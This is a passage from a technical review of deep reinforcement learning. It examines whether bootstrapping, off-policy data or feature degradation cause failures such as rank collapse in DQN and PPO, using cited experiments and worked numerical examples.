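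An offline experiment could fill these gaps. Researchers would record the targets an agent produces for a fixed set of transitions throughout a training run. They would rescale the targets to a constant mean and spread, and blend successive rounds so that no target changes by more than a set amount per update. One network would train on the whole sequence, and another would train for just as long on the final targets alone. Both would then learn the same new targets.

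If the first network had a higher error on the training transitions, its history would have slowed fitting. If it had a higher error only on transitions held back from training, its history would have harmed generalisation. Repeating the test after re-warming the learning rate would show whether either kind of damage is permanent.

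## Whether bootstrapping or the source of the data is to blame

An agent's targets change because it bootstraps and because its policy improves, and its data change because it acts. Experimenters can remove these causes one at a time, and the results have led to two different diagnoses. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse of learned features to bootstrapping. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute low scores to training on data that the learner did not collect. These diagnoses can both be right, because Kumar's group mainly measured the rank of the features and Ostrovski's measured scores.

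### Collapsing rank in offline training

Kumar and colleagues compute effective rank from the *singular values* of the features, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, which measure the features' overall size along each of d perpendicular directions:

effective rank = smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is 0.01. Singular values are square roots of the variation along each direction, so weak directions count for more than they do in a measure based on variation itself. In the earlier example, with variation split as 70, 29.5, 0.4 and 0.1 per cent, the effective rank was 2. The singular values are proportional to 8.37, 5.43, 0.63 and 0.32. The first three make up only 97.9 per cent of their sum, short of the required 99 per cent, so the effective rank by this formula is 4. A low value by this formula therefore means a severe collapse.

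One study trained DQN offline on 2.5 million transitions per Atari game, recorded during an earlier agent's training. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank of a 512-feature layer fell, often to between 20 and 100. Scores generally fell with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse.

In a gridworld of 256 cells, the rank of the learned features fell further with 200 gradient steps per round of fitted Q-iteration than with 10. The features of online DQN agents also collapsed earlier when the agents made more updates per step of play. But bootstrapping doesn't always collapse the features. On three of the simpler simulated robots, the rank of SAC's features rose with more updates and the agent performed well. More updates lowered the rank only on a four-legged robot.

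### Removing one source of change at a time

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues first removed bootstrapping. They trained the Atari network on *Monte Carlo returns*, the discounted rewards that followed each move in the recorded game. The rank rose and then levelled off. This comparison also removes target drift, though, because recorded returns never change.

Experimenters separated the two in the gridworld, where they could compute the current policy's exact values and use them as targets. These targets still changed with the policy, but they contained none of the network's own estimates. The rank did not fall significantly, and longer training could raise it.

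They also did the reverse, keeping bootstrapping but evaluating one fixed policy. The rank fell again.

| | Bootstrapped targets | Targets without the network's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Rank falls (Atari) | Rank rises, then levels off (Atari) |
| Changing policy | Rank falls (Atari, gridworld) | No significant fall (gridworld) |

In a further gridworld test, the network started every round with new random weights, and the rank still collapsed. Igl and colleagues attributed lasting damage to a network keeping features that suited old targets, but that can't explain this collapse, because a new network has never trained on old targets. Only the targets carry anything from one round to the next. If the previous network blurred the difference between two states, the new targets lack part of that difference, and a new network can't recover it from them.

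### How repeated fitting weakens some directions

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model in which the network doesn't fit its targets completely. Let y be the list of targets, Q the list of predictions for the same state-action pairs, and G a matrix of how similarly the network treats each two pairs. Each round minimises

‖Q − y‖² + c · QᵀG⁻¹Q

The second term penalises predictions that differ between pairs the network treats alike. The constant c stands in for stopping gradient descent early. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q − y + cG⁻¹Q = 0, and therefore

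Q = Ay, where A = G(cI + G)⁻¹

In a direction where G has the value g, A multiplies the target by g/(g + c). With c = 1, it multiplies the target by 0.9 when g = 9 and by 0.5 when g = 1.

Let R be the list of rewards and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to another. The bootstrapped target is R + γPQ(k), so

Q(k+1) = A[R + γPQ(k)]

If Q starts at zero, writing out the rounds gives Q = AR + γAPAR + γ²APAPAR + … A reward that arrives j steps later passes through A a total of j + 1 times. If the agent learns from full returns instead, every reward passes through A once.

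Suppose there are two components with A = diag(0.9, 0.5), both rewards are 1, γ = 0.99 and P is the identity, so that each component leads back to itself. The correct value of both is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Each round replaces the estimate q with a(1 + 0.99q), where a is 0.9 or 0.5:

| Round | Component with a = 0.9 | Component with a = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
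| 3 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 0.99 | 5.7 |
| Limit | 8.26 | 0.99 | 8.3 |
| One regression onto full returns | 90 | 50 | 1.8 |

Solving q = a(1 + 0.99q) gives the limits, q = a/(1 − 0.99a). The network fits one component 1.8 times as well as the other, but the value it learns for that component is 8.3 times as large.

The imbalance is largest when the targets have stopped moving, so in this model the harm comes from building targets out of imperfect estimates, and their movement is only a symptom. Slowing the targets would delay the imbalance without reducing it, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that slower targets rarely helped.

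#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem based on this recursion assumes a fixed policy, a fixed dataset, initial estimates of zero, a positive c in every round and an A that never changes. It also assumes the matrix S = γPA is *normal*, meaning its singular values equal the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Under these conditions, there is an infinite sequence of rounds along which the singular values of the matrix that turns rewards into values become more and more uneven, so the matrix's effective rank never rises from one of these rounds to the next. If S is also positive semi-definite, as in the example, the sequence includes every round.

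Kumar and colleagues relax the normality assumption by measuring rank with eigenvalues, which extends the theorem to almost all matrices. The extended theorem still doesn't cover some simple games. In the three-state chain, for example, if the network fits every state equally well, S moves value in only one direction along the chain, and neither version of the theorem applies.

More uneven values don't always lower the effective rank, either. In the example, the weaker direction still makes up about 11 per cent of the total, so the effective rank stays at 2. It falls only when the weakest directions together make up 1 per cent or less of the total.

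The model also conflicts with an experiment in the gridworld, where more gradient steps per round made the collapse worse. In the model, more steps per round correspond to a smaller c, which brings A closer to the identity and reduces the imbalance. With c = 0, both components would reach 100.

To account for this, a second analysis uses a network of at least three layers without activation functions. Gradient descent enlarges the strong directions of this network's features much faster than the weak ones, so more steps within a round lower the rank. To extend the analysis to many rounds, Kumar and colleagues assume that each round minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the rank, weighted by λ. They prove that once the new targets are close enough to the previous estimates, each round lowers the rank by at least the remaining error divided by λ. The result again predicts collapse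 when the targets are hardly moving. But the preference for low rank is already part of the assumption, so the proof adds only that the reductions in rank accumulate over rounds.

### Bootstrapping from actions outside the data

A year later, an overlapping group narrowed the claim. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, trained networks in four ways on 1 per cent of the recorded data from two Atari games:

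| Method | Next action used in the target | Feature similarity of successive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regression onto Monte Carlo returns | None | Stays low |
| Offline SARSA | The recorded one | Stays low |
| TD-learning | A new sample from the policy that made the recording | Keeps rising |
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | Keeps rising |

The dot product φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) measures the similarity of the two feature vectors, and it grows when they point in closer directions or get longer. It kept rising even while the average value estimate was steady.

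SARSA and TD-learning both bootstrap and estimate the value of the same policy. They differ only in whether the next action is in the dataset. Suppose a recorded game moves from square 3 to square 4 and then right. SARSA builds its target from Q(4, right), which has a training example. TD-learning may sample "left" instead and use Q(4, left), which may not have a training example. Without one, no target corrects that estimate directly, so it depends entirely on how the network generalises from other moves.

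Kumar and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the cause is bootstrapping combined with gaps in the data, not bootstrapping alone. The 2020 test with a fixed policy couldn't show this, because its targets also used actions from a policy other than the one that collected the data. The new evidence is also limited, because it concerns the similarity of successive features and not their rank.

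Bootstrapping may also affect which features the network learns, even when training is stable. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows in theory that TD-learning and Monte Carlo regression lead to different features. That analysis assumes that updating one state's features does not change the features of other states, so it excludes the generalisation that matters in the SARSA comparison.

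An online agent can fill gaps in its data. If its targets rely on an untried action with a high estimated value, the agent will soon try that action and add the result to its data.

### Two agents, one stream of data

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much this correction matters. In *tandem training*, an active agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent plays only for evaluation but trains on the same batches in the same order, so the data drift in the same way for both. Both agents use Double DQN with the same architecture and differ only in their random initial weights.

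Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that its partner learned from. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values, and this worsened as training continued.

To test the role of bootstrapping, they trained the passive network on the active network's targets, so that both networks received the same inputs and targets throughout. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in scores shrank only a little, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping had made the errors larger but was not their main cause.

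In the corridor, one error can be enough to keep the passive agent from reaching a prize. Suppose the active agent walks right and rarely tries "left" on square 3. The correct value of that move is 0.9 × 3.65, or about 3.28, compared with 4.05 for "right". If the passive network's estimate for "left" is 4.3, the passive agent moves back and forth between squares 3 and 2 and never reaches a prize. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would make the same move, but its buffer would then fill with left moves from square 3, and training on their targets of 3.28 would pull the estimate back down.

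Other tests support this explanation. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's score rose as a share of the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, presumably because it doesn't make the agent choose new actions. A larger replay buffer mostly slowed the passive agent's decline rather than preventing it. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so a lack of training was not the problem.

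The gap shrank greatly, and in some games closed completely, when the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent had not taken.

#### Failure without any drift

In *forked tandem training*, the passive agent starts as an exact copy of a trained agent. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the resulting data. Although the copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. It decayed somewhat more slowly when the copy trained on the original's last replay buffer, which held data from many slightly different policies.

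Neither replacing Q-learning with SARSA nor training on Monte Carlo returns prevented the collapse. In the Monte Carlo version, one frozen policy supplies the data, and the targets are the returns it obtained. Neither the data distribution nor the targets drift, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The prediction error on the recorded play fell, but the agent that acted on those predictions failed. When it started from new random weights instead of copied ones, it never did better than random play.

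This is strong evidence that drift does not cause every failure of deep RL. Data drift helps keep the agent working during online training, because each time the policy changes, the new data expose its mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that inadequate data and a network that generalises too freely together cause the failure, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. They conjecture that deep RL for control is unstable on "(almost) any fixed data distribution" unless something else constrains the network.

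Agarwal and colleagues, however, had earlier trained strong offline agents on a complete record of 200 million frames. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the size of that dataset, compared with a buffer of one million transitions.

### How much of its own data an agent needs

The gap between the agents shrank substantially when both played and the passive one drew 10 to 20 per cent of each batch from its own games, and it disappeared when that share was half.

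Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter version of this experiment on 55 Atari games in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. One agent generated 10 per cent of the data and the other 90 per cent, and both trained on the same batches from a shared buffer. The agent that generated less data did significantly worse. Because both learned from identical data, the range of states and actions covered can't explain the gap. The agents differed in how closely the data matched their own behaviour.

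Coverage seems to matter as well. Lin and colleagues trained ensembles of ten agents, each of which generated a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most games, the individual members did worse than a single agent with the same total amount of data. But they did better than the 10 per cent agent in the paired test, even though their data came from more policies. The wider variety of experience probably made up for part of the mismatch.

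Better features can also make up for some of the lost performance. In Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning, each ensemble member has extra outputs that learn the other members' value functions. This reduced the performance loss on both Atari and simulated robots, even though each member still played only a tenth of the games.

### What passive learning implies for inseparability

Tandem training is close to the experiment needed to test whether features and control are linked through the data, but the passive agent still learns its features from a value loss. In one variant, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent use the active agent's lower layers and trained only the layers above them. The passive agent performed better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when only its readout was trained passively.

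The same stream of data was therefore good enough for learning a readout but not for learning a whole network. This supports Saheb Pasand and colleagues' view that representation learning and control are inseparable. Learning good features seems to require data gathered by a policy that uses those features, so that the policy's mistakes show up in training.

But the features that worked for the passive agent came from another agent. A learner doesn't have to build features from its own experience if it can take them from an agent that did. This is still a form of separation between representation learning and control, and it is consistent with the success of some frozen encoders.

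The result could also arise because a readout alone has fewer adjustable weights than a whole network, and so less freedom to extrapolate wrongly. Training a passive readout on other frozen features, such as those of a contrastive encoder or a random network, would help decide between these explanations. If the readout controlled the game well only with the active agent's features, the quality of those features would matter, not just the number of weights.

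### Using less bootstrapping in recent agents

Recent work offers several ways to depend less on bootstrapping. An *n-step target* adds up n recorded rewards before using the network's estimate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared two offline agents with the same network sizes and training objectives, except that one used n-step returns. On many tasks, the n-step agent improved more as the dataset grew and reached higher final performance.

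Longer targets depend more on the recorded actions, however. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive an approximate formula for the typical squared error of the value at the start of a task with H steps:

squared error ≈ (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²

Here L is the average squared gap between prediction and target, and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative if they are worse than what the learned policy would do. The formula assumes that the sequence of states is deterministic and that errors at different steps are only weakly related.

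Suppose H = 100 and L = 0.01. With one-step targets, the typical error is 1, although each prediction misses its target by only about 0.1. With ten-step targets and the same L, the typical error falls to 0.33 if the recorded actions are nearly as good as the policy's (Ā = −0.001), but rises to 1.83 if they are worse (Ā = −0.02). The best amount of bootstrapping therefore depends on where the data came from.

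Xu and colleagues' method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as for the best of several actions sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise it bootstraps immediately. On long offline tasks, choosing where to bootstrap mattered more than bootstrapping as little as possible. The method outperformed both one-step and fixed n-step targets, even though most of its targets covered only one or a few steps.

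One reason to keep bootstrapping is that it can join pieces of different games. If one recording goes from square 2 to square 4 and another goes from square 4 to the large prize, bootstrapping carries the prize's value back to square 2, even though no recording covers the whole route. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found that Monte Carlo methods can also do this when a network generalises across states. They suggest that bootstrapping may be less necessary for this purpose with large models.

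#### Controlled bootstrapping

In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep one-step bootstrapping but change how the agent builds the target. They describe a loop that starts when an action produces a reward. The update raises the action's value in state s and, because successive screens have similar features, also in the next state s′. The maximum in the target then tends to select the same action again, which raises the value further. For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the loop could push the estimate as high as 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the action produces the reward only once.

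Their agent trains several value networks. For each target, one network picks the next action and another estimates that action's value. After a positive reward, the target cannot use the action that earned it. The agent also caps the targets using returns from trajectories that follow its current preferences.

The ban on repeating an action breaks the loop, but it can also make a correct target wrong. If pressing the same button pays a coin every turn, the best next action is to press it again, but the ban forces the target to use a worse action.

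Chen and colleagues tested four Atari games without this ban. The ban clearly helped in *Alien*, where rewards are frequent. In the other three, the agent did about as well without it and sometimes slightly better. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play each, the full method had an interquartile mean score of 1.070, compared with 1.045 for BBF, a strong earlier agent. BBF had the higher mean, 2.247 to 1.799. The full method also predicts distributions of returns and resets layers whose largest weights grow out of proportion, so its scores don't isolate the effect of controlled bootstrapping.

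The loop involves both suspected causes, since it needs a bootstrapped target and a network that generalises from one state to the next. The experiments change which estimate enters the target but not how much of the target comes from estimates, so they can't show whether an online agent would keep a higher feature rank if it bootstrapped less.

### Separating the causes in a large online agent

Bootstrapping lowers the rank of the features even when the data and policy are fixed, and the SARSA comparison suggests that this happens mainly through actions missing from the data. Unsuitable data can make control fail without bootstrapping or drift. Monte Carlo targets kept the rank up in the offline Atari test but did not stop the policy from failing in forked tandem training. These were different experiments, but together they suggest that high rank does not guarantee good control.

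It remains unclear how much each cause contributes in a large agent that learns online. Online agents bootstrap, but they also keep correcting their estimates with new data. Bootstrapping less doesn't always protect the features. Kumar and colleagues found that the rank of Rainbow's features still collapsed with frequent updates, even though Rainbow uses multi-step returns. In Saheb Pasand and colleagues' experiments, PPO's features became much more uneven during training.

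An experiment could vary both causes at once. To remove bootstrapping while letting the targets follow the policy, researchers would restore the game to a stored state, take the stored action, let the current policy play to the end, and use the discounted return as the target. These returns would be the large-scale counterpart of the exact values in the gridworld. Computing them would take a lot of computation, but it is feasible because game emulators can save and restore states.

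To vary the source of the data, each agent would draw 0, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of its batches from its own play and the rest from a recording of another agent's training. The recording would supply the batches in their original order, as in tandem training. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) adds a comparison with an agent that can sample the complete final buffer from the start of training. This comparison would show whether the gradual arrival of the data matters separately from its source.

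All the agents would evaluate their current policy, one group with bootstrapped targets and the other with played-out returns. A categorical loss would limit the effect of target size. The researchers would measure scores and the effective rank on the same set of states. They could also record the two parts of the gradient in Wu and colleagues' formula, one due to new data and the other due to changed targets.

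If bootstrapping alone causes the collapse, effective rank should fall in every agent trained on bootstrapped targets, regardless of what share of its data it collected itself. If gaps in the data are also necessary, the rank should recover as that share grows. If an agent trained on Monte Carlo returns, with no data of its own, kept a high rank but still played badly, the source of the data would be limiting control in a way that doesn't show up in effective rank.

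## Whether degraded features cause poor control

The effective rank of the features and the agent's scores often fall together, as they do in offline Q-learning. This correlation can't establish whether degraded features cause poor control or are only a byproduct of training. If they are a cause, improving the features should improve play.

An agent with useless features can still play the corridor perfectly. Suppose a network gives every square the same single feature, 1, with a readout weight of 3 for "right" and 2 for "left". It can't tell the squares apart and most of its value estimates are wrong, but it still follows the best policy, which is to walk right from every square. If the near prize rises from 1 coin to 4, the best move from square 1 becomes "left", worth 4 coins against 3.28 for "right", while "right" remains best everywhere else. No readout weights can then make the network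 choose the best move on every square. Completely collapsed features must therefore hurt performance in any game where the best action depends on the state. It is much less clear whether milder degradation also does.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Bad features can cause bad control, because the readout can't separate states that need different actions. Bad control can cause bad features, because an agent that plays badly meets few kinds of states and few rewards from which to learn. Or a common cause, such as a learning rate that is too high, can damage both. The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time:

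| Explanation | Improve only the features | Worsen only the play |
|---|---|---|
| Bad features cause bad control | Scores rise | Features stay the same |
| Bad control causes bad features | Scores stay the same | Features degrade |
| A common cause damages both | Scores stay the same | Features stay the same |

If there is a common cause, the correlation should also disappear among agents for which that cause is the same. Timing gives weaker evidence. If feature rank falls long before scores do, poor play can't have caused the drop in rank, but a common cause could still have affected the features first. More than one explanation can be true, since bad features and bad play could make each other worse.

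Experimenters cannot easily change only the effective rank to test its effect on control. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) point out in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* that nobody can set effective rank directly. An experimenter has to change the architecture, the loss or the optimiser, and each of these can affect control in other ways.

### Narrow and broad sweeps

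Gulcehre and colleagues studied offline agents, mostly DQN. In a narrow sweep on Atari, with one algorithm, batches of 32 transitions and a few learning rates, agents with a higher effective rank near the end of training tended to score higher. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features scored as well as the best agents in the narrow sweep, and some with high rank played badly.

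The learning rate could have produced the correlation in the narrow sweep. In a separate test of twelve learning rates, the agent had low rank and played badly at both ends of the range, but for different reasons. At very low learning rates it had barely begun to learn, while at very high ones many of its ReLU units died. (A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and a dead one outputs zero for every input.) Dead units limit rank, so if 500 of 512 units are dead, the effective rank can't exceed 12.

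The same rank can also mean different things at different points in training. An agent with a rank of 5, for example, might be about to improve or might already have failed. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases of offline training. At first, rank drops abruptly, sometimes to a single digit within a few updates, while the agent learns simple behaviour. This drop does no apparent harm. Rank then rises as the agent learns to play well. In some runs it later collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses with it.

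The activation function affected final rank even more than the learning rate did. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1, raised the final rank by about 67. To see whether higher rank went with better play, Gulcehre and colleagues compared agents above and below the median rank. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the ReLU agents with higher rank led by 1.15 in normalised score, while the tanh agents with higher rank led by only 0.19. On Asterix, where rewards are frequent, the leads were 0.09 and 0.01. Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences treatment effects, but the two groups also differ in learning rate and other settings, so the differences can't be attributed to rank alone. They acknowledge that hidden factors such as dead units may confound the comparison.

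Their best evidence comes from changes that raised rank without improving play:

- A large weight on CURL's contrastive loss prevented the collapse in rank but lowered scores. Moderate weights had little effect on either.
- Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, kept a much higher rank than DQN with the same architecture and data, but scored lower. It also lost a larger share of its score when the experimenters shifted or rescaled the images.
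- In forked tandem training, a copy of a trained agent gained rank when it learned from Monte Carlo returns, while its performance fell.

The comparison with behaviour cloning is the least informative, since an imitator can't easily outplay the agents it copies. In the forked experiment, however, rank and performance moved in opposite directions within the same agent, so a higher rank is not enough for good control.

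A very low rank may still be harmful, since the ReLU agents performed poorly only when their rank was severely low. Rank also had some use for choosing a learning rate without playing the game. After two million updates, choosing the agent with the highest rank gave an average regret (the shortfall from the best choice) of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest dead units. After twenty million updates, the order reversed, with 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units, so someone who didn't know how far training had progressed couldn't tell which measure to trust.

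### Indicators that point both ways

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues ran a similar test with plasticity as the outcome instead of scores. They reasoned that if a network property causes plasticity loss, its correlation with plasticity should have the same sign in every setting. They trained 128 DQN agents on variants of the photograph-naming game, with different images, rewards, optimisers and random seeds. In two of the three reward schemes, the agent's answers didn't affect which image came next, so the targets moved while the data distribution stayed fixed. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network and measured how well it could fit ten random functions within 2,000 steps each.

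The size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units each correlated positively with plasticity in one game and negatively in another. Networks with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity on CIFAR-10 photographs but slightly less on MNIST digits. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign of the correlation depended on how the game gave rewards.

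None of these properties is therefore a general measure of plasticity, but a reversed correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect. Suppose a higher rank always helps, but in one game most high-rank agents use an optimiser that damages the network in another way. The correlation in that game could be negative even though raising any agent's rank would help it. So while the test is strong evidence against explaining plasticity loss by a single property, it is only weak evidence against rank being one of several causes.

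Lyle and colleagues propose that the loss surface becomes harder to descend. Networks copied late in training learned new functions more slowly and less steadily, but their error didn't level off early at a high value, as it would have if they were stuck in a poor solution. To check whether any movement away from the initial weights would make the surface harder to descend, the researchers compared gradient descent on moving targets with random weight changes of the same size. Under gradient descent, the steepest directions of the surface sharpened faster, and corrections for some inputs began to increase the error on others, which did not happen with random changes.

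Curvature doesn't always change in the same direction either. In the deep networks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained, total curvature nearly vanished as rank and returns fell. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because total curvature can fall while the steepest direction sharpens. Depth looks like a common cause, because it weakened the gradients, and weak gradients could have harmed both the features and the agents' play without either harming the other.

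### How PPO collapses

The case for causation is stronger in PPO, where bad features could ruin a policy through a specific mechanism. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with separate actor and critic networks and no normalisation layers. To strengthen the effects of drift, they increased the number of *epochs*, or passes over each batch of experience, to 6 or 8 on Atari (the usual number is 4) and to 15 or 20 on the robots (the usual number is 10).

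In every environment, the inputs to the actor's last hidden layer grew during training. The actor's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot experiments (four robots, each with two activation functions). With more epochs, the inputs grew faster and the rank fell sooner. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots.

After a collapse on Atari, nearly all the units in the actor's last hidden layer were dead, so the output depended only on the readout's bias. The agent therefore chose its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. On the game *Phoenix*, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so a failing critic was probably not the cause.

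Changing the number of epochs is an imperfect way to control drift, however. Going from 4 epochs to 8 doubles the number of updates on each batch, and so over the whole run. If collapse required a certain number of updates, agents with 8 epochs would reach it after half as much play. Moalla and colleagues also found that agents with the usual 4 epochs collapse on *Phoenix* if they train for 200 million steps instead of 100 million, which fits this simpler explanation as well as it fits drift.

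#### Why clipping stops limiting the policy

PPO is supposed to prevent sudden changes to the policy. For each action in the batch, let r be its current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.1, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage stops producing a gradient once its probability reaches 0.55. The policy's *trust region* is the range in which it is meant to stay.

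Clipping switches off the gradient from one example, but updates on other examples can still move the same probability. This does little harm if different states have very different features. For example, if state x has features (1, 0) and state y has features (0, 1), changing the readout weights to suit x leaves the probabilities in y unchanged.

Moalla and colleagues analyse the opposite case, with a single surviving feature. Suppose it is 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the agent has two actions, each with a probability of 0.5 in both states. Let d be the difference between the readout weights of the two actions. The probability of the first action is then

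1 / (1 + exp(−d · feature))

Suppose the first action turned out well in both states, so the updates increase d. When d reaches 0.067, the action's probability in y is 0.55 and clipping removes the gradient from y. But its probability in x is only 0.517, so updates on x keep increasing d until it reaches 0.201. The probability in y is then 0.646, which is 29 per cent above its old value instead of the permitted 10 per cent. If the feature had opposite signs in x and y, updates on each state would partly undo updates on the other, and an action that had worked well in one state could become less likely there.

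This suggests a vicious circle in which clipping limits the policy less as the features of different states become more alike, and larger policy changes can then damage the features further. Once the features barely distinguish states, new batches no longer improve the policy, and the policy can't recover. Consistent with this, the average gain in PPO's objective per batch fell towards zero around the time of the collapse, and the network became much worse at fitting new targets.

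The measurements support only part of the circle. Near a collapse, probabilities fell far below the lower clipping limit, but while the rank was high, Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between rank and these violations. On Atari, the trouble seemed to begin at single-digit ranks. They therefore limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. They still recommend protecting the features throughout training, because the decline that ends in collapse begins much earlier. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the earlier decline had already made the agent play worse.

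#### Proximal Feature Optimization

To test the mechanism, Moalla and colleagues extended the trust region to the features. *Proximal Feature Optimization*, or PFO, adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

c · average of ‖z(s) − z_old(s)‖²

Here z(s) is the list of inputs to the last hidden layer's activation function in state s, and z_old(s) is the same list from the network that collected the batch. The penalty acts on these inputs because gradients can't pass back through a dead unit's output. A second version also includes the earlier layers. Moalla and colleagues set c without tuning, choosing the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as PPO's objective. For the last layer on Atari, c was 1.

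PFO was tested where the collapse had been worst, with 15 runs per game (five at each number of epochs). None of the runs on *Phoenix* or *NameThisGame* collapsed. With PFO, feature rank was higher, fewer units were dead, the network fitted new targets better, and the policy stayed closer to its trust region. The best scores also rose slightly. PFO reduced the collapse in the longer runs on *Phoenix* as well.

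Other changes to the agent had more mixed results:

| Change | Effect on the actor's features | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| PFO | Higher rank | No collapse on *Phoenix* or *NameThisGame* |
| Actor and critic share layers, frequent rewards | Fewer very high and very low ranks | Less collapse |
| Actor and critic share layers, *Gravitar* | Rank collapses | Performance collapses |
| Adam's running averages reset or made to fade faster | Higher rank on Atari | Sometimes better, but still collapses |

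Sharing layers helped even though it lowered the highest ranks, so the benefit came from avoiding collapse rather than from a richer representation. The changes to Adam raised the rank but didn't prevent collapse, which again suggests a higher rank isn't enough to prevent it.

*Gravitar* has rare rewards. To check whether that explained the difference, Moalla and colleagues hid 90 per cent of the rewards in *Phoenix*, and sharing layers then hurt there too. This is evidence that rewards affect features, since the game and the architecture stayed the same. Ordinary training also supports this, because in most environments the critic's rank fell substantially only after the policy had started to fail and rewards had become rarer. Bad control therefore seems to degrade the critic's features, even if the actor's features helped to cause the bad control.

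### The policy's standard deviation

Some failures of PPO that look like damage to the network start with how the agent explores. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, PPO usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean μ, and the standard deviation σ sets how widely the agent explores around it. Agents often reduce σ as they become more certain. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., October 2026) showed that reducing σ can by itself make the network harder to train.

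For a single action a, the part of the log-probability that depends on μ is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²). Its derivative with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a typical action lies about σ from the mean, a typical gradient is proportional to 1/σ. The second derivative, which measures curvature, is −1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and curvature 100 times larger. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the highest safe learning rate falls by a factor of 100. Grieco and colleagues prove versions of these results for PPO's clipped objective.

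To check that σ causes the change, they trained a simulated robot arm and reset σ to its initial value every 500 iterations. Across 30 runs, the gradients grew slightly faster than 1/σ between resets, and the curvature grew roughly as 1/σ². Because each reset changes σ abruptly but leaves the network's other weights unchanged, these results are much better evidence of causation than a correlation over a whole run.

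Grieco and colleagues then re-examined a popular test of plasticity in which a four-legged robot walks on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapses on this task, while PPO with weight decay and adjusted Adam settings doesn't. They took the values of σ from the runs with weight decay and imposed them on ordinary PPO. Over 100 seeds, ordinary PPO then earned comparable reward, and the final policies performed equally well with their random noise switched off. Weight decay had apparently helped by keeping σ high, not by keeping the weights small, which shows how easily researchers can credit the wrong mechanism. Because the environment itself changes in this test, the result is weak evidence of how much damage drift does in a fixed environment.

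The same comparison changed the result for *continual backpropagation*, which reinitialises a small share of the network's least useful units. Earlier work had found that it beat weight decay alone, but without the policies' random noise it earned about 20 per cent less reward than weight decay. Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ fully explains the success of many such methods. This goes too far, because they imposed only one method's σ values on ordinary PPO.

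In another experiment, σ fell as in ordinary PPO, but the learning rate was reduced in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, as the curvature result predicts, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000 while other methods reached about 4,000. The gap could come from too little exploration or a learning rate that became too low to keep up with the changes in friction.

A shrinking σ can't explain the collapses that Moalla and colleagues saw on Atari. Atari agents choose from a fixed set of actions, so their policies have no σ. Their collapsed policies were also too random, whereas a shrinking σ makes a policy more predictable. Grieco and colleagues did not test whether a small σ lowers the rank of the features. Their study supports the idea that training difficulties and poor adaptation have a common cause, but PPO can evidently fail in more than one way.

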